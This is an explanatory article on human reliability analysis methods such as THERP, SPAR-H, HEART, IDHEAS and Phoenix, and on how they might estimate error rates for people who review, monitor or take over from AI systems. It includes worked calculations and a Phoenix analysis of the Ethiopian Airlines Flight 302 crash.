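# Predicting human error in people who oversee or act on AI: human reliability analysis, THERP and the evidence on over-reliance

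## How human error rates are predicted

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating how likely a person is to fail at a task on which safety depends. It began in nuclear weapons assembly and nuclear power, and analysts have since applied it to the oil industry, air traffic control and road transport. These methods usually produce a human error probability (HEP), which is the number of errors of a given kind divided by the number of opportunities for that error. An HEP of .01 means one error in a hundred opportunities. The oldest and best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia Laboratories began developing in the early 1960s. Researchers disagree about whether these methods can predict the errors of clinicians, drivers and operators who rely on artificial intelligence (AI).

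When errors have been counted, a human error probability (HEP) is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, cite a study of twelve experienced inspectors who measured the positions of holes in a steel plate and calculated the coordinates. The inspectors made 9 arithmetic errors in 698 opportunities, an HEP of about .01. Analysts have to estimate HEPs for the tasks that most concern safety engineers, because severe accidents are rare and no two crews face quite the same one, so such counts hardly exist.

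### Why reactor engineers wanted a number

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a reactor, analysts list the chains of events that could damage the core, give every pump, valve and power supply in each chain a probability of failing, and combine the results. Some of these chains also depend on what people do. For example, after a large pipe break in one type of reactor, the emergency pumps draw on a water tank that runs low after 20 to 30 minutes. The operators then have to switch the pumps by hand to water that has collected in the containment building. If they do this wrongly or late, running dry can wreck the pumps. The analyst can get a failure rate for the pumps from engineering records, but also needs a figure for the operators, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that they never fail.

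Swain and Guttmann complained that many analysts left out human error or made unrealistic assumptions about it, and thought either could lead to dangerous conclusions. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, Kelly and Boring's 2009 training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), quotes an estimate that human error contributes 50 to 70% of the risk at nuclear plants. It puts ordinary human performance at one error in every 100 to 1,000 attempts, far less reliable than typical hardware.

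*Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces the field to weapons reliability work in the 1950s. Swain presented an early version of THERP at a Human Factors Society symposium in 1962, and his group spent the rest of the decade collecting data on human performance, mostly to support the assembly of nuclear weapons. In 1969 Swain met Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø laboratory, and the two discussed using the technique on power plants. Swain got the chance to do so when he and Guttmann did the human reliability analysis for WASH-1400, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

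WASH-1400 contained only summaries of that analysis, and readers found it hard to see where the probabilities had come from. The handbook was meant to explain their origin. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) reported that the two had been working on the handbook for two years. They issued a draft for comment in October 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, and the final edition, *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, in 1983. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explained how to carry out such an analysis as part of a PRA.

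### THERP step by step

Suppose a control room operator has to start a standby pump. The operator follows a written procedure of fewer than ten steps, with a box to tick for each, and a colleague then checks the work against the same procedure. All the probabilities in this example come from the 1980 draft, not the 1983 edition.

The analyst begins by defining the *human failure event*, which is a person's failure, including a failure to act, that disables a safety function in the risk model. In this example, the crew leaves the pump stopped. The definition does not assign blame. Swain and Guttmann defined an error as an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, and they held that most errors in a well-organised plant come from the design of the work and few from the worker's character. To save work, Kelly and Boring add a test at this point, in which the analyst can give the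 event a pessimistic probability, such as .5, and check whether the plant's overall risk changes. If it hardly does, there is little reason to do the detailed analysis.

Next the analyst splits the task into steps, using the procedure, training materials and interviews with people who do the job. Starting the pump can go wrong in three ways: the operator may skip the step, reach for the wrong switch, or turn the right switch the wrong way. Another analyst might split the task more finely. Boring notes that the field has no agreed standard for this, which makes it hard to compare results from different methods.

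The analyst then draws the steps as an *event tree*. Each step is a fork, with success on the left and failure on the right, and each fork starts from the success branch of the one before. A failure path is a route from the top of the tree to a failure at the bottom. Kelly and Boring say that analysts now more often use the fault trees and event trees of the wider risk assessment, but that the THERP tree better shows the order of actions and the points where somebody can correct a mistake.

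In Swain and Guttmann's tables, the probability of skipping a step in a short procedure with tick boxes is .001. The probability of choosing the wrong switch from a group of identical ones, told apart only by their labels, is .003. The probability of turning a switch the wrong way is .0005 if the switch works in the direction people expect. Each figure has a range. For choosing the wrong switch, the range is .001 to .01, and Swain and Guttmann thought there was only about a 10% chance that the true value lay outside it.

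Few of these figures are measurements. The wrong-switch figure started as .002 in a data bank from 1962, and Swain and Guttmann raised it to .003 because operators in a typical nuclear plant have trouble relating controls to their functions. They described most of their HEPs as "derived data", meaning extrapolations from related tasks (some only marginally related) or their own best judgement. They called this "a regrettable state of affairs" and said a start had to be made somewhere.

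The analyst then adjusts for *performance shaping factors* (PSFs), the conditions that raise or lower an error probability, such as panel layout. Grouping switches by function reduces the probability of choosing the wrong one from .003 to .001, and clear lines on the panel that trace the plant's piping reduce it to .0005. If a switch works against a strong habit, the probability of turning it the wrong way rises a hundredfold to .05, or to .5 under high stress. For step-by-step work under moderately high stress, the analyst doubles the tabulated values. Under extremely high stress, the tables no longer apply, and the analyst uses .25 for both experienced workers and novices.

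The last factor is *recovery*, the detection and correction of an error before it does harm, most often by a second person. Swain and Guttmann estimate that someone doing a routine check with a written procedure has a .10 probability of missing an error. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each failure path, then adds the results to get the total probability of failure.

| Failure path | Calculation | Probability |
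|---|---|---|
| Operator skips the step; checker misses it | .001 × .10 | .00010 |
| Operator picks the wrong switch; checker misses it | .999 × .003 × .10 | .00030 |
| Operator turns the right switch the wrong way; checker misses it | .999 × .997 × .0005 × .10 | .00005 |
| Crew leaves the pump stopped | Sum of the paths | .00045 |

The checker reduces the total failure probability from .0045, or about one failure in 220 attempts, to about one in 2,200. Moderately high stress doubles the error probabilities of both the operator and the checker, so the total with the checker quadruples to .0018.

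The multiplication is accurate only if the .10 is, and that figure depends on how the two people work together. *Dependence* is the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely. Swain and Guttmann graded it in five levels, from zero to complete, with an equation for each. If the colleague reads the instructions aloud while the operator carries them out, and is supposed to check at the same time, they assumed high dependence and a miss rate of .5. The crew then leaves the pump stopped about once in 445 attempts, five times as often as with a miss rate of .10.

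### What a second person is worth

The checker's figures matter beyond reactors, because a person who reviews the output of an AI system is also a checker. Swain and Guttmann gave these values in the 1980 draft:

| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, with a checklist or written procedure | .10 | .05 to .5 |
| Routine, without written materials | .20 | .10 to .9 |
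| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | .05 | .01 to .10 |
| Hands-on check that involves measuring something | .01 | .005 to .05 |
| One person reads the instructions and checks while the other acts | .5 | none given |

Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their own experience of weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who caught between 30% and 90% of defects. The inspectors did worst when defects were rare (1% of items or fewer), when the work was passive and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once. Swain and Guttmann chose a detection rate at the high end of that range because they thought plant checks were less passive than most factory inspection and the signals were better defined.

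Swain and Guttmann attributed the misses to expectation. A checker who believes that the operator is reliable assumes that the work is right, and often fails to see an error in plain view. The same expectation limits the benefit of extra checkers. In one experiment with electronics inspectors, the first inspection found 45% of the defects, the next two found about 15% more each, and those after the sixth found essentially nothing. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge. Swain and Guttmann expected plant staff to be less motivated, and advised analysts to give no credit for more than two checkers on a routine task.

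The same draft gives an extreme example, in which a supervisor tells an operator to restore one valve. The operator will forget about one time in a thousand, and because that is so rare, the supervisor seldom checks. Swain and Guttmann estimated a .9 chance that, when the operator forgets, the supervisor wrongly believes the job is done. The probability of both errors is .0009, which rounds to the operator's own .001, so they told analysts to ignore the supervisor.

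People don't always carry out checks as the rules require. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt and watch the assembler apply it. Swain and Guttmann instead saw the inspector ask the assembler what the torque should be, while the assembler watched the inspector's face rather than the meter. An analyst who assumed this check caught nine errors in ten would have understated the failure rate by a factor of ten. Swain and Guttmann also expected people to misuse checklists half the time by ticking off several steps together, and some reviewers of their draft thought even that was optimistic.

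In WASH-1400, Swain and Guttmann had themselves made the optimistic assumption that colleagues err independently, when they analyzed the changeover from the water tank described earlier. They gave each of the three people expected in the control room a .5 chance of overlooking the meter that showed the tank running low and a .1 chance of being unprepared for the change, so the chance that nobody was ready was about one in 10,000. In the 1980 draft they allowed for dependence among the three, and the figure rose to .003. The chance that an unready crew would then also fail to act within two minutes of the alarm rose from .001 to .01. Together the two corrections raised the estimated probability of that failure path about 300-fold.

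The estimate for the whole task barely changed, though. An operator who acted in time still had a .01 chance of choosing the wrong pair of switches, and that error made up most of the total in both versions. An assumption about dependence can therefore be wrong by a factor of hundreds and barely affect the result if another error dominates. The same mistake does great harm when the second person is the main defence, as someone overseeing an AI often is.

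### What later methods changed

THERP has many descendants. Boring credits Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, with identifying 39 distinct methods, and notes that much of what the newer ones do comes from THERP. With HEART (1986), instead of breaking a task into steps, the analyst matches the whole task to the nearest of a set of predefined tasks and then modifies that task's HEP for the conditions. SPAR-H (2005) simplifies THERP to a worksheet with eight PSFs. In the version that Kelly and Boring teach, a diagnosis starts with an HEP of .01, which the analyst multiplies by 5 if the diagnosis is highly complex, by 10 if the operators have little training and by 50 if the display is missing or misleading. CREAM, which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, focuses on the operator's thinking, on the argument that earlier methods had neglected it. With ATHEANA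 (2000), the NRC turned to context and to finding situations that lead a crew to take a harmful action, as opposed to leaving out a needed one. IDHEAS, also from the NRC, is based on more evidence, including data tables the NRC has compiled on topics such as combinations of PSFs, dependence between tasks, error recovery and variation in completion times. Phoenix, the subject of *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)*, traces dependence between human failure events to their shared causes, and its procedure is general enough for use outside nuclear plants.

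Boring is wary of ranking these methods by generation. Swain and Guttmann had already discussed thinking, context and harmful actions. Analysts still use THERP widely, while some of its successors go unused.

### Four jobs that people do with AI

Swain and Guttmann acknowledged two gaps in their work. They had not studied the use of computer systems and video readouts, and they gave no probability for errors of judgement because they had too few recorded cases. Both gaps matter for AI, to different degrees in each of the four jobs that people commonly do with it.

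*Judging a recommendation.* Here a person decides whether to accept what the AI proposes, as when a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspicious area, or a doctor weighs a suggested diagnosis. Swain and Guttmann's figures for checkers, including the .10, are for faults that are directly observable and need no interpretation, such as a wrong switch position. The .10 therefore doesn't fit a person judging a recommendation about something like a faint shadow on a lung, which has to be interpreted.

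When a person monitors a system that acts, the machine does the work and the person watches, as when a car steers itself along a motorway and the driver remains responsible. A *silent failure*, one that comes with no warning, is the hard case for the person watching. Figures in the 1980 draft give a rough idea of how much a warning helps. An operator fails to respond to a single alarm about once in 10,000 times, whereas an operator who looks over the panels at the start of a shift, with no alarm, overlooks one indicator lamp in the wrong state 99 times in 100.

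In a *takeover*, the system meets something it cannot handle and asks the person to resume manual control. The person gets a warning, but may have only seconds to respond and may have been thinking about something else. In the WASH-1400 estimates that Swain and Guttmann reprinted, the chance that an operator fails to act correctly in an extreme emergency is nearly 1 in the first minute, still .9 after five minutes, and .1 after half an hour. Those estimates are for reactor crews facing dozens of alarms in a major accident, and should not be applied to a driver whose car asks them to take over at roadworks. They do show how strongly the chance of failure depends on the time available.

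*Supervising several systems remotely.* One operator in a control centre oversees several driverless vehicles, drones or machines and steps in when one needs help. Requests for help can arrive together. Swain and Guttmann estimate that an operator at a reactor panel has a .0001 chance of missing an alarm that sounds alone. When alarms sound within a very short time of each other, they put the chance of missing any given one at .003 for five alarms and .05 for ten.

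In all four jobs, the machine gives, or seems to give, a judgement that can mislead the person, a hazard that the control-room operator with a switch did not face. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of searching and judging for oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because the software suggested it. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not mark. Swain and Guttmann used the same terms more broadly, for doing a step wrongly and for leaving one out, whether or not a machine was involved. *Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system less well than the task requires, usually because the system has been reliable.

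Following an AI that is right more often than the person is usually sensible, and none of these terms implies otherwise. *Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong and the person could have done better. Establishing this requires the *unaided error rate*, which is how often the same people err on the same cases without the AI. For example, a radiologist who misses a tumour that the software also missed might have missed it without the software.

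There are four broad views on predicting error rates for people who oversee or act on AI. Some researchers would extend the existing methods, treating an AI as another piece of plant equipment that requires new performance shaping factors (PSFs) and new table entries but no new theory. Others want new models because people's reliance on an AI changes with its record, its explanations and its mistakes, which they believe makes a fixed table of error probabilities the wrong starting point. A third group has less faith in either kind of prediction and would count errors in trials where the experimenters know when the AI is wrong. The most sceptical critics doubt that a person has an error probability in the way that a pump has a failure rate, and would rather redesign the work.

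## The case for extending existing methods

Much of the work people do with AI resembles work that reliability analysts have studied for decades. A radiologist who reviews software's marks on a scan is checking another's work, and a driver who takes the wheel when a chime sounds is responding to an alarm. Reactor crews also have to deal with misleading instrument readings, so bad advice from an AI is not a wholly new problem.

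THERP can already represent automation bias as dependence between the software's error and the human's. Suppose a radiologist reading alone misses a certain kind of tumour 10% of the time, and then reads a scan on which the software has missed one. If the software's miss has no influence, the radiologist's chance of missing the tumour stays at 10%. Under THERP's equation for low dependence, (1 + 19N)/20, where N is the unaided probability of a miss, it rises to about 15%. Under the equation for high dependence, (1 + N)/2, it rises to 55%. The analyst still has to decide which level of dependence fits, but doesn't need a new kind of model to express the effect.

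### From reactors to hospitals and roads

Bell and Holroyd reviewed these methods for Britain's Health and Safety Executive and note that analysts have used THERP in medicine as well as offshore. They class HEART as a generic method, and SPAR-H and CREAM as nuclear methods with wider application. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods Selection Guidance for NASA* (Chandler, Chang and colleagues, 2006) recommends methods for the agency to use. Kelly and Boring say that data sets for aviation were compiled in the 2000s, and they have their students work through two cases of medical misadministration.

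The later methods are easier to apply in new settings. The early ones required an analyst to find a predefined task that resembled the new one, an approach that *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) describes as inflexible and prone to mismatches. With SPAR-H, the analyst decides only whether the work is a diagnosis or an action, and then rates eight conditions, including the time available, stress, training and the interface. All eight exist on a hospital ward. Reviewing an AI's suggestion doesn't need a new table entry, because deciding whether to believe the suggestion is a diagnosis and clicking to accept it is an action.

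HEART still requires some matching, but its task types are broad. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART in the context of Z-numbers*, which applies the method to electrical work, sets out the calculation:

HEP = G × [(E₁ − 1) × P₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × P₂ + 1] × …

G is the base error probability for the type of task. Each E is the largest factor by which a condition, such as inexperience, can multiply that probability, and each P is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how far that condition applies. The analyst chooses from 38 conditions.

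Suppose a plant operator has to isolate a bypass line by following a procedure, with some checking. The base probability of error is .003. Five conditions make error more likely, and each has a maximum multiplier and a proportion of that effect, which the analyst judges. The operator is fairly new (3, at .4), has learned a technique that is the opposite of the right one (6, at 1) and underestimates the danger (4, at .8). Management's aims conflict (2.5, at .8) and morale is low (1.2, at .6). Adjusted for these proportions, the multipliers are 1.8, 6, 3.4, 2.2 and 1.12, which give a human error probability of .27. The five judgements together raise the base probability about 90 times, so two analysts who disagree about the proportions can reach very different answers.

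Hospital researchers have used HEART mainly to improve how work is done. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors* applies it to the labels that nurses and doctors read when they give drugs, and cites earlier uses in surgery. *Nurse-Task Matching Decision Support System Based on FSPC-HEART Method* uses a variant to assign tasks to nurses. These uses make it plausible that HEART could also help a hospital choose how an AI presents its advice. They are weaker evidence that the HEPs are accurate, since a hospital can benefit from thinking systematically about labels even if the probabilities are wrong.

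*Data driven-based human reliability analysis for individualized human supervision and reliability evaluation* (He, 2023), from the University of Duisburg-Essen, adapts CREAM to driving. An analyst using CREAM normally rates nine conditions, counts how many improve reliability and how many reduce it, and uses the two counts to place the person in one of four *control modes*. These range from "strategic", in which the person plans well ahead and has an HEP between .00005 and .01, to "scrambled", in which the person hardly thinks before acting and has an HEP between .1 and 1. The paper replaces the nine conditions with ten measures that a car can record: its forward and sideways speed and acceleration, and the time to collision with vehicles in six positions around it. Each measure adds or subtracts up to one point, and the total gives the driver's control mode from moment to moment.

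He tried this on two people in a simulator, each with more than ten years' driving experience, using 120 seconds of data from each. To reduce the need for expert judgement, He used clustering algorithms to set the boundaries between good, neutral and bad values of each measure, and compared three of them. The three roughly agreed for one driver, but for the other, two put the score around the tactical mode (an HEP of .001 to .1) and the third put it mostly in the strategic mode. The third algorithm always produced three groups, so good driving could earn points, while the other two often found only one or two groups, which He scored as neutral or bad. Choosing the algorithm therefore still required some of the expert judgement that clustering was meant to reduce.

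The score did pick out a risky moment. The driver with the lower scores came up behind another vehicle at about 127 km/h, with as little as 1.69 seconds to collision, braked too lightly to slow down, changed lanes and then steered repeatedly left and right. The paper attributes this to time pressure and the driver's inexperience with the simulator, and proposes that a car could warn its driver when the score falls, or take over if it falls far enough. That use is reasonable, but four minutes of driving are too few to show how often drivers err. Since both people drove manually, the experiment also provides no evidence of how much a driver would trust an automated system.

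### An AI alert in SPAR-H

Suppose software alerts a hospital doctor that a patient may be bleeding internally, and the doctor must decide whether to act on the alert. This is a diagnosis, so the analyst starts with SPAR-H's *nominal human error probability (HEP)* of .01, the expected error rate when every condition is ordinary (for an action, it is .001). The alert is hard to interpret, so the analyst rates the interface as poor, which has a multiplier of 10. The case is moderately complex and the doctor is under high stress, each of which has a multiplier of 2. The other five conditions are ordinary and have a multiplier of 1.

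Multiplying everything gives .01 × 10 × 2 × 2 = .40. Simple multiplication can produce a probability above 1, though, so when three or more conditions have multipliers greater than 1, the analyst uses a corrected formula:

HEP = N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

N is the nominal HEP, here .01, and C is the product of all the multipliers, here 40. The result is .40 / 1.39, or about .29. The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so the HEP stays below 1 however large C gets. A nominal HEP of .01 means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying those odds by 40 gives 40 to 99, or 40 errors in 139 attempts.

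Now suppose a second analyst looks at the same alert and rates the interface as good, because the text is clear and appears where the doctor will see it. The multiplier is then .5 and C is 2. Only two conditions now make matters worse, so the analyst simply multiplies and gets .02. The full range of ratings for the interface gives these results:

| Rating of the interface | Multiplier | C | HEP |
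|---|---|---|---|
| Good | .5 | 2 | .02 |
| Nominal | 1 | 4 | .04 |
| Poor | 10 | 40 | .29 |
| Missing or misleading | 50 | 200 | .67 |

The doctor, the patient and the software are the same in every row. The HEP depends on how the analyst classifies the AI, and more than one of these ratings is defensible. SPAR-H has no level between nominal and poor, so choosing one over the other changes the HEP sevenfold. The wording of the levels doesn't determine which rating is correct, because an alert can be legible and still be wrong, so the same interface is good or misleading depending on whether the alert is right.

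A defender of the method can answer that the analyst should have rated the alert twice, once for when it is right and once for when it is wrong. Risk analysts routinely put a working instrument and a failed one on separate branches of a tree, and they can do the same with an AI. If one alert in ten is wrong, the doctor's overall HEP is .9 × .02 + .1 × .67, or about .085. This improves on a single rating and needs no new theory. Nearly four fifths of the expected errors come from the wrong alerts, so the overall HEP depends mostly on the .67.

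Boring and Blackman trace most of SPAR-H's multipliers to THERP's tables. The nominal error probability of .01 is for a control room crew with 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The multiplier of 10 for a poor interface comes from valves with unclear or ambiguous labels, and the multiplier of 2 for complexity comes from operators who face four alarms at once. THERP had no entry for a missing or misleading interface, so SPAR-H's developers used its worst interface value, which was for a control that works against a strong habit. The error probability of .67 for a doctor who receives bad advice from an AI therefore depends on how often operators turn a backwards switch the wrong way.

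Even less evidence supports the .5 multiplier for a good interface. THERP gave no formula for crediting favourable conditions, so SPAR-H's developers inferred the multipliers below 1 by expert judgement, with no direct link to data, and deliberately kept their effect small. Boring and Blackman add that the conditions may overlap, and that their effects may not multiply as the method assumes. Both problems seem likely with AI. For example, if doctors rely on the software more when a case is hard, complexity changes the effect of the interface, and an analyst who rates the two separately will miss that interaction.

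### Ranking designs with rough numbers

An error estimate can be badly wrong and still be good enough to choose between two designs. Suppose a condition in HEART can multiply errors by up to 6, and an analyst judges that it applies at half strength with an old drug label and at one tenth strength with a new one. For this condition, HEART multiplies the base error probability by 3.5 for the old label and 1.5 for the new one, so the old label should cause about 2.3 times as many errors. The base probability cancels out of this ratio, as does every condition that the two labels share, so the comparison is the same even if the base is ten times too high.

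The same argument applies to the doctor and the alert. If the hospital can improve the interface from poor to nominal, SPAR-H predicts that errors will fall from .29 to .04. If the true nominal HEP for doctors is .001 instead of .01, the figures become about .04 and .004. These estimates are much lower, but the hospital should still improve the interface. Designers and safety managers often need to make comparisons like this, such as which of two screens to buy or whether to spend money on training or staffing, and for these the obscure origins of the .01 matter little.

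Ranking designs correctly requires each multiplier to change the error estimate in the right direction, and that direction is less certain for an AI than for a valve label. Clearer labels help people find the right valve and have no obvious drawback. A clear and confident display of an AI's advice may help a doctor when the advice is right, but may also make the doctor more likely to accept it when it is wrong. An analyst who gives the display a multiplier of 0.5 in both cases assumes that the second effect doesn't exist. If that effect is large and the AI is wrong often enough, the analyst will rank the worse design higher.

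A ranking also cannot establish that the better design is safe enough. A regulator who wants no more than one missed bleed in a thousand needs the absolute probability of a miss, which depends as much on the base probability as on anything else.

### Calibrating new multipliers

The best reply to these objections is that analysts could measure the values they now borrow. SPAR-H's developers have revised its multipliers before. Between the 1995 and 2005 versions, they raised the multiplier for missing procedures from 10 to 50 and the one for a poor interface from 5 to 10. They had set the multiplier for poor teamwork at 10 by likening it to poor training, and they cut it to 2 for diagnoses and 5 for actions. Boring and Blackman describe these changes as a mixture of expert judgement and closer matching to other methods. Analysts could set a first multiplier for AI advice in the same way and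 refine it as they collected data.

Nuclear researchers have begun to replace the old data. *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute that uses records of operators in full-scale simulators of digital control rooms. The analyst breaks a procedure into small tasks of 22 types, each with its own error probability, such as .00011 for checking whether an alarm is on, .00216 for a diagnosis and .0153 for a simple continuous adjustment of a control. The analyst then applies weights, several of which suit work with software: 3 or 5 for a complex interface, 2 or 3 for the support that computer-based procedures give, and 10 for inattentiveness. The task probabilities come from the simulator records, while Kim and colleagues call the weights "established". To cover work with an AI, the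 method would need a weight for it.

EMBRACE also includes an equation for running out of time, which shows more clearly what recalibration would involve. The probability that a crew fails to finish a task in time is

1 − Φ[ln(Tₐ / Tᵣ) / σ]

where Tₐ is the time available, Tᵣ is the time required, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The constant σ describes how much response times vary, and the simulator data put it at .3403. A crew with one and a half times as long as it needs fails about 12% of the time. With twice as long it fails about 2% of the time, and with three times as long about .06%. The same equation could describe a driver who has to take over from an automated car. The .3403 comes from trained crews following emergency procedures, and drivers who have been looking at their phones surely vary more, but researchers can estimate a new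 σ from driving simulators and keep the rest.

For the doctor's alert, a hospital could run a trial in which doctors judge similar cases without the AI, with correct advice and with wrong advice. Suppose they err in 10% of cases unaided, 4% with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. Correct advice then multiplies the unaided error rate by .4, and wrong advice multiplies it by 3. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the expected error rate is .95 × .04 + .05 × .30, or about .053, roughly half the unaided rate. These figures are invented, but a large hospital could easily run such a trial, and the results would be far better evidence than a THERP table on valve labels.

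The multipliers are useful only if they hold outside the trial. Suppose a second hospital buys an AI that is wrong in 20% of cases. A defender of the existing methods would keep the .4 and the 3, change the proportions and predict an error rate of .8 × .04 + .2 × .30, or about .09. This prediction is sound if doctors at the second hospital accept wrong advice as readily as those in the trial did. They may not, because an AI that errs four times as often gives them more reason to distrust it. If they become more sceptical, the 3 is too high, and the .4 may be too low because they will also reject some good advice. Other researchers want new models mainly because an AI's errors can change how readily people accept its advice, whereas an ambiguous valve label has no such effect on the people who read it.

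## The case for new models of people working with AI

If people's trust in an AI changes as they use it, an error probability that was right when they started can be wrong a year later. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) discusses this and other difficulties in applying the existing methods to work with AI. This criticism comes from inside the field, as Boring also traced SPAR-H's multipliers back to THERP.

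An analyst using an existing method must first decide where the AI fits in it. Skogstad and colleagues find several options. SPAR-H's interface rating already covers the adequacy of software. The analyst could also count the AI as added complexity, as a gap in training or, if people come to treat it as a colleague, as part of teamwork. But the developers of these methods chose their values with other systems in mind, so Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and conditions for AI. They add that nobody can reliably predict the behaviour of a system with billions of parameters, and that any analysis of a system that keeps learning is soon out of date.

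The person's job changes too. Skogstad and colleagues expect people in hazardous industries to stay involved in decisions for some time, at least to handle exceptions. They worry that the official role will stay the same while the person gradually trusts the AI more, understands it less and reacts later. They rework the old joke about 99% boredom and 1% terror as "99.9999% boredom and 0.0001% not realizing you should have taken control". An analyst who studies the official role would then miss how the work has changed, and would probably overestimate how well the person does it.

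An AI can also have indirect effects, by changing how many people an employer needs, what training they get and how much standing their profession has. Skogstad and colleagues cite the view of Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, that the status of airline pilots has fallen from just below an astronaut's to just above a bus driver's. An analyst might learn of such changes in interviews, but a worksheet with eight conditions has no obvious place to record them.

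In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) accepts that digital controls and automation may have created new ways to fail, but doubts that AI adds more. Bye, who works on the Halden project, an international programme of nuclear safety research, argues that the person's role matters more than the technology behind it, and that most modern methods already start from the person. This is a good reason not to invent a method for every new technology, but a weaker reply to Skogstad and colleagues, who worry mainly about the role.

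### Modelling the thinking behind an error

SPAR-H can give a doctor a .67 chance of error without explaining what goes wrong in the doctor's thinking. The developers of the NRC's IDHEAS method wanted such an explanation. The NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016) reviews thousands of papers and technical reports on human performance and sorts the findings under five mental functions: noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. For each function, it lists the immediate causes of failure, the psychological mechanisms behind them, and the conditions that trigger those mechanisms.

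The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) turns this into a procedure. The analyst splits the person's job into critical tasks and decides which functions each task needs. Failure of any one function is a *cognitive failure mode* and can make the whole task fail. The fifth function is now coordination between teams, because a team, like a single person, can perform the other four.

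Each failure mode gets a probability from 20 conditions. Three of them set the base value: how familiar the situation is, how complex the task is, and whether the information is available and reliable. The others, which include training, the interface and how transparent the system is to its users, have weights that raise the base value. IDHEAS-ECA adds the effects of these weights, whereas SPAR-H multiplies them:

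HEP = B × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …]

B is the base value and each w is a weight. With a base of .01 and weights of 3 and 2, the result is .01 × 4, or .04. Multiplying the weights would give .06. The analyst separately estimates the chance that the person runs out of time and combines it with this result.

An AI fits into this scheme better than into SPAR-H's because the analyst can separately rate wrong advice as unreliable information and an unexplained recommendation as a lack of transparency. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) for Nuclear Power Plant* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version for reactor control rooms, and two of its failure modes resemble automation bias. One is ending the search for critical data too soon, as a radiologist might after seeing the software's mark. The other is dismissing critical data, as a doctor might when a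 blood test contradicts the software's diagnosis. A hospital could respond to the first error, for instance, by hiding the software's marks until the radiologist has finished a first reading, and to the second by displaying the contradictory test result beside the diagnosis.

The probabilities are less of an advance. In the 2017 version, a structured panel of experts estimated them for control-room crews trained to work together, an assumption that fits poorly for a doctor alone on a night shift. Xing and colleagues still listed THERP's equations for dependence between errors.

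### Tracing errors to shared causes

The Phoenix method has more layers. In *Phoenix*, Ekanem and Mosleh present it as an attempt to combine the best features of existing methods with a model of how people think, called IDAC ("Information, Decision and Action in Crew context"). IDAC originally modelled reactor operators, who gather information, decide what to do and act as members of a crew.

The analyst starts with a safety function, such as keeping an aircraft in stable flight, and draws a *crew response tree*, a flowchart of the points at which the crew can go right or wrong. For each possible error, the analyst picks the relevant failure modes from a standard list of 19: nine for information, seven for decisions and three for actions. The failure modes are then linked to their causes in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table for each effect that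 gives its probability under every combination of its direct causes.

A network has the advantage of deriving the dependence between errors from their causes, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a level of dependence. In an invented example, two doctors review the same AI diagnoses. One in ten of the AI's mistakes comes with a persuasive explanation, and each doctor accepts half of those but only 5% of the others, or 9.5% of all the mistakes. If the doctors' errors were independent, both would accept the same mistake 0.9% of the time. The network gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 2.7%, which is three times as high because a persuasive explanation makes both doctors more likely to accept the mistake. THERP can't derive that difference from its cause. The NRC has since moved in the same direction as the network approach, with a dependence model in which the analyst works out how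 a first failure changes the conditions for later actions.

#### Flight 302

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, soon after take-off. A faulty sensor on the left of the Boeing 737 MAX read 74.5 degrees, indicating that the nose was far too high, while the right-hand sensor never read more than 15.3. Software called MCAS, which relied on the left sensor alone, pushed the nose down. After it did so a second time, the pilots cut the electrical power to the stabiliser on the tail, as the checklist required. But they had left the automatic throttle on, and the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. They turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and they never regained control.

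In 2026, Jafarli and Al-Douri applied Phoenix to this accident in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*. Their tree shows that the crew had to hold the control column, disengage the autopilot and the automatic throttle, cut the power, and adjust the stabiliser by hand. They identified eight human failure events, with 13 occurrences of seven failure modes. Nine of the 13 occurrences were failures of action. The analysis is most useful where it shows how the failures were connected. The crew didn't respond to the stall warning that should have prompted them to turn off the automatic throttle. The first officer then concluded that the hand wheel wasn't working, when the real problem was speed, and that misjudgement led the crew to restore the power.

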